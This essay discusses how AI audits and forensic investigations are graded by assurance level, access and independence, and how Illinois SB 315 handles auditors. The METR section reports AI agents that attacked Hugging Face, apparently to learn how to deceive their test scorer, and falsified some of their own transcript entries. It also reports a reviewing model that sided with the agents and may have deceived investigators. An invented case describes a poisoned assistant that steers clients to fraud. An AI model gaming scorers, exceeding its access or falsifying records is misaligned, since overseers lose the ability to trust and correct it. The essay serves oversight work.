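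Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

Financial auditing has a similar distinction. An accountant who gives limited assurance mostly asks questions and compares figures, then reports that nothing suggested the accounts were wrong. For reasonable assurance, the accountant tests the underlying records and states that the accounts give a fair picture. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The AAL-1 example resembles limited assurance because the auditor reports only what they did not find, while in the AAL-2 example the auditor reports what they confirmed.

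A higher assurance level does not always mean stronger evidence for the same claim. The AAL-1 example is about what a model can do, while the AAL-2 example is about whether a company followed its procedure. A company can follow its procedure and still release a dangerous model if its tests are poor.

The levels also describe how an auditor works without indicating how often the auditor is right. Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches and give no detection rates for any of them. A report that states its level should therefore also state the detection rate of its main tests, if anyone has measured it.

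### Which claims need access to a model's internals

In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) grade confidence in findings about the cause of an incident by the investigator's level of access. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access includes logs, prompts and records of the model's actions, but not the model's internals. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs.

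They illustrate the scheme with an invented case. A financial firm uses another company's model as an assistant for its clients. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have corrupted the model's training examples, altered a document that the assistant consults, or hidden instructions in its input. A model update or weak transaction controls could also be the cause.

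| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | White-box | Corrupted training examples are linked to the steering | High |
| The financial firm | Grey-box | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the steering, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
| A regulator | Black-box | The assistant behaved harmfully in a systematic way, for an unknown reason | Low |

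The regulator may also be testing a different version, because the provider has since updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, like Facchini, want a record of which version produced each output, and they want it to be dated and verifiable.

The scheme works best for claims about causes. Suppose corrupted training examples and an altered document would each make the assistant recommend the product in nearly every relevant conversation. The recommendations then have a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two causes, and collecting thousands more would not help the regulator decide which cause is responsible. The firm can get better evidence by running the assistant with and without the document.

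Even with good access, the strength of the firm's finding depends on how many times it ran the assistant, which the example does not specify. If the document caused steering in 5% of conversations, the firm would have a 36% chance of seeing no steering in 20 runs.

The provider's "high" confidence is also questionable. Dehghantanha and Homayoun concede that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are "often approximate" in large models, depend on assumptions and are hard for others to reproduce. Suppose such a method identifies the training examples as the cause in 90% of cases where they are and in 60% of cases where they are not. That finding would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, despite the provider's full access. Researchers could measure these rates by corrupting the training data of some models and not others. The provider could also retrain the model without the suspect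 examples and see whether the steering stops.

For claims about behaviour, the regulator may have the best evidence. Enough realistic conversations with the same version of the assistant can put an upper bound on how often it recommends the product, whereas inspecting the weights does not provide a rate at all. Authentic transcripts also show what the assistant told particular clients, even if the provider has since changed the model. Confidence therefore depends on both the claim and the access:

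| Claim | Inputs and outputs | Logs and settings | Weights and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant recommended the product to these clients | Strong, if the transcripts are authentic | Can confirm the transcripts | Add little |
| It does so in fewer than 1% of conversations | Strong, with a large and realistic sample from the same version | Help to recreate real conditions | Weak without a behavioural test |
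| An altered document caused the steering | Usually weak | Strong, if the firm can run the assistant with and without it | Add little |
| Corrupted training examples caused it | Usually weak | Can exclude some other causes | Potentially strong, especially with retraining |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as "not a validated standard" because nobody has tried it on a collection of real investigations. They also note that the people a failure first affects often can't get the evidence that would best explain it. The affected firm can lose the exact text given to the model within moments unless it keeps logs, and the provider usually keeps the weights and training data.

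### Grading the auditor's independence

In that case the provider had the most access and the least independence. It blamed its own training data, which makes its finding more believable. If it had blamed the firm's document instead, the firm would have had good reason to want a second opinion.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 in each of three respects. The grades are meant for AI agents, whether they are auditing or being audited.

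| Respect | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The organisation reviews itself | Another party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access |
| Shared technology | The auditor uses the same model as the system under audit | The check does not rely on machine learning, as when a person repeats it by hand |
| Evidence | The agent's own account of what it did | Records that nobody could have fabricated undetected, even as the system created them |

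A separate organisation that the audited company pays gets a grade of 2 for control. Logs that the provider could alter get a grade of 1 for evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, because a weakness in one respect can undermine strength in the others.

Shared technology matters because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. If a system and its auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss it is

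p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 20%, both miss the fault 4% of the time if their errors are independent, 12% if the correlation is 0.5, and 20% if it is 1, in which case the auditor adds nothing.

Adding more auditors of the same kind helps only up to a point. If the correlation between auditors is 0.5, even a huge panel provides no more evidence than two independent auditors, by the same correction as for similar prompts. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families counted as roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

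Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, using a human team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure needs caution because it comes from a mathematical model with assumed inputs, not from observed audits. They assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first agent, and that the internal team reports a fault 60% of the time. Multiplying the remaining 10% by 60% gives 6%, so these two assumptions appear to determine nearly the whole result. If the shared portion were 50% instead, the same multiplication would give 30%.

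Evidence can receive a high grade and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a project that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 because their contents might have been only partly read, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the software's limit of about 8 megabytes. A signed record of the first 8 megabytes can be authentic without covering the rest. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to state separately whether each important observation finished, what population it came from and what the auditors excluded.

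### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

One investigation shows how these limits can affect the wording of a conclusion. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's offices.

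OpenAI supplied nearly all the material. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, and OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps, but they could not search its systems themselves or run the main model involved.

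OpenAI also set the dates in scope, agreed seven questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits. It also discloses that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected judgement calls in drafting the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

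To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can rule out a missing share of 5% with 95% confidence only if at most one message is untraceable, so the report would be easier to check if it also gave the number of untraceable messages.

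METR writes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' test, rather than by stealing answers. "Seemed" marks this as an inference, and "primarily" allows for other motives. The inference has some support beyond the agents' stated aims. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so answers would have been of little use to them, whereas learning how to deceive the scorer might have helped.

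The conclusion does not explain why the models were inclined to act this way, because how the behaviour arose in training was outside the investigation's scope. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could have contributed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR treats causes in training as a separate question and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Similarly, in the financial case, transcripts could show what the assistant did but not whether its training was responsible.

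The investigation does not fit neatly into one of the four assurance levels. Six days is short even for AAL-1, but the unredacted transcripts and staff interviews are closer to AAL-2. Its grades for independence would also be uneven. METR is a separate organisation that took no fee, but it worked by invitation and had no enforceable right of access, so it would score below 3 for control. Most of the evidence was OpenAI's own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

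The investigation would get its lowest grade for shared technology. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had deceived them. A finding that relied only on this analysis would get 0, while one that a person had checked by hand could get 3.

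Under the lowest-grade rule, a finding that depends on GPT-5.6 Sol alone would rank no higher than OpenAI's review of itself. That ranking reflects a real weakness, but it hides the benefit of having outsiders choose which questions to investigate with the data. Readers therefore need all three grades, preferably for each main finding.

### What Illinois requires auditors to state

METR investigated because OpenAI invited it, but a new Illinois law, SB 315, will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement begins on 1 January 2028, except that every developer gets at least 90 days from the date on which it first counts as "large" under the law.

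The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that the audit assesses the developer's internal controls and governance. These are conclusions about compliance, not about whether a model is safe. The law's requirements include writing, publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer with a weak framework might still comply, much as the DNA laboratories could comply with a vague standard.

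Neither law firm's summary mentions a duty to state a level of assurance, a detection rate or an error rate. But the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may lead auditors to state a level of assurance as accountants do. Readers will also need to know what an auditor counted as "substantial" compliance, for the same reason they need to know an equivalence margin.

The law is more specific about access and independence. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes under the law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, reports that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer other than the audit fee, and that the fee cannot depend on the result.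 Because the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement would score 2 out of 3 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

Outsiders may not see everything the auditor writes. According to DLA Piper (2026), developers must keep each unredacted report while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but the law gives no state body an explicit right to see it.
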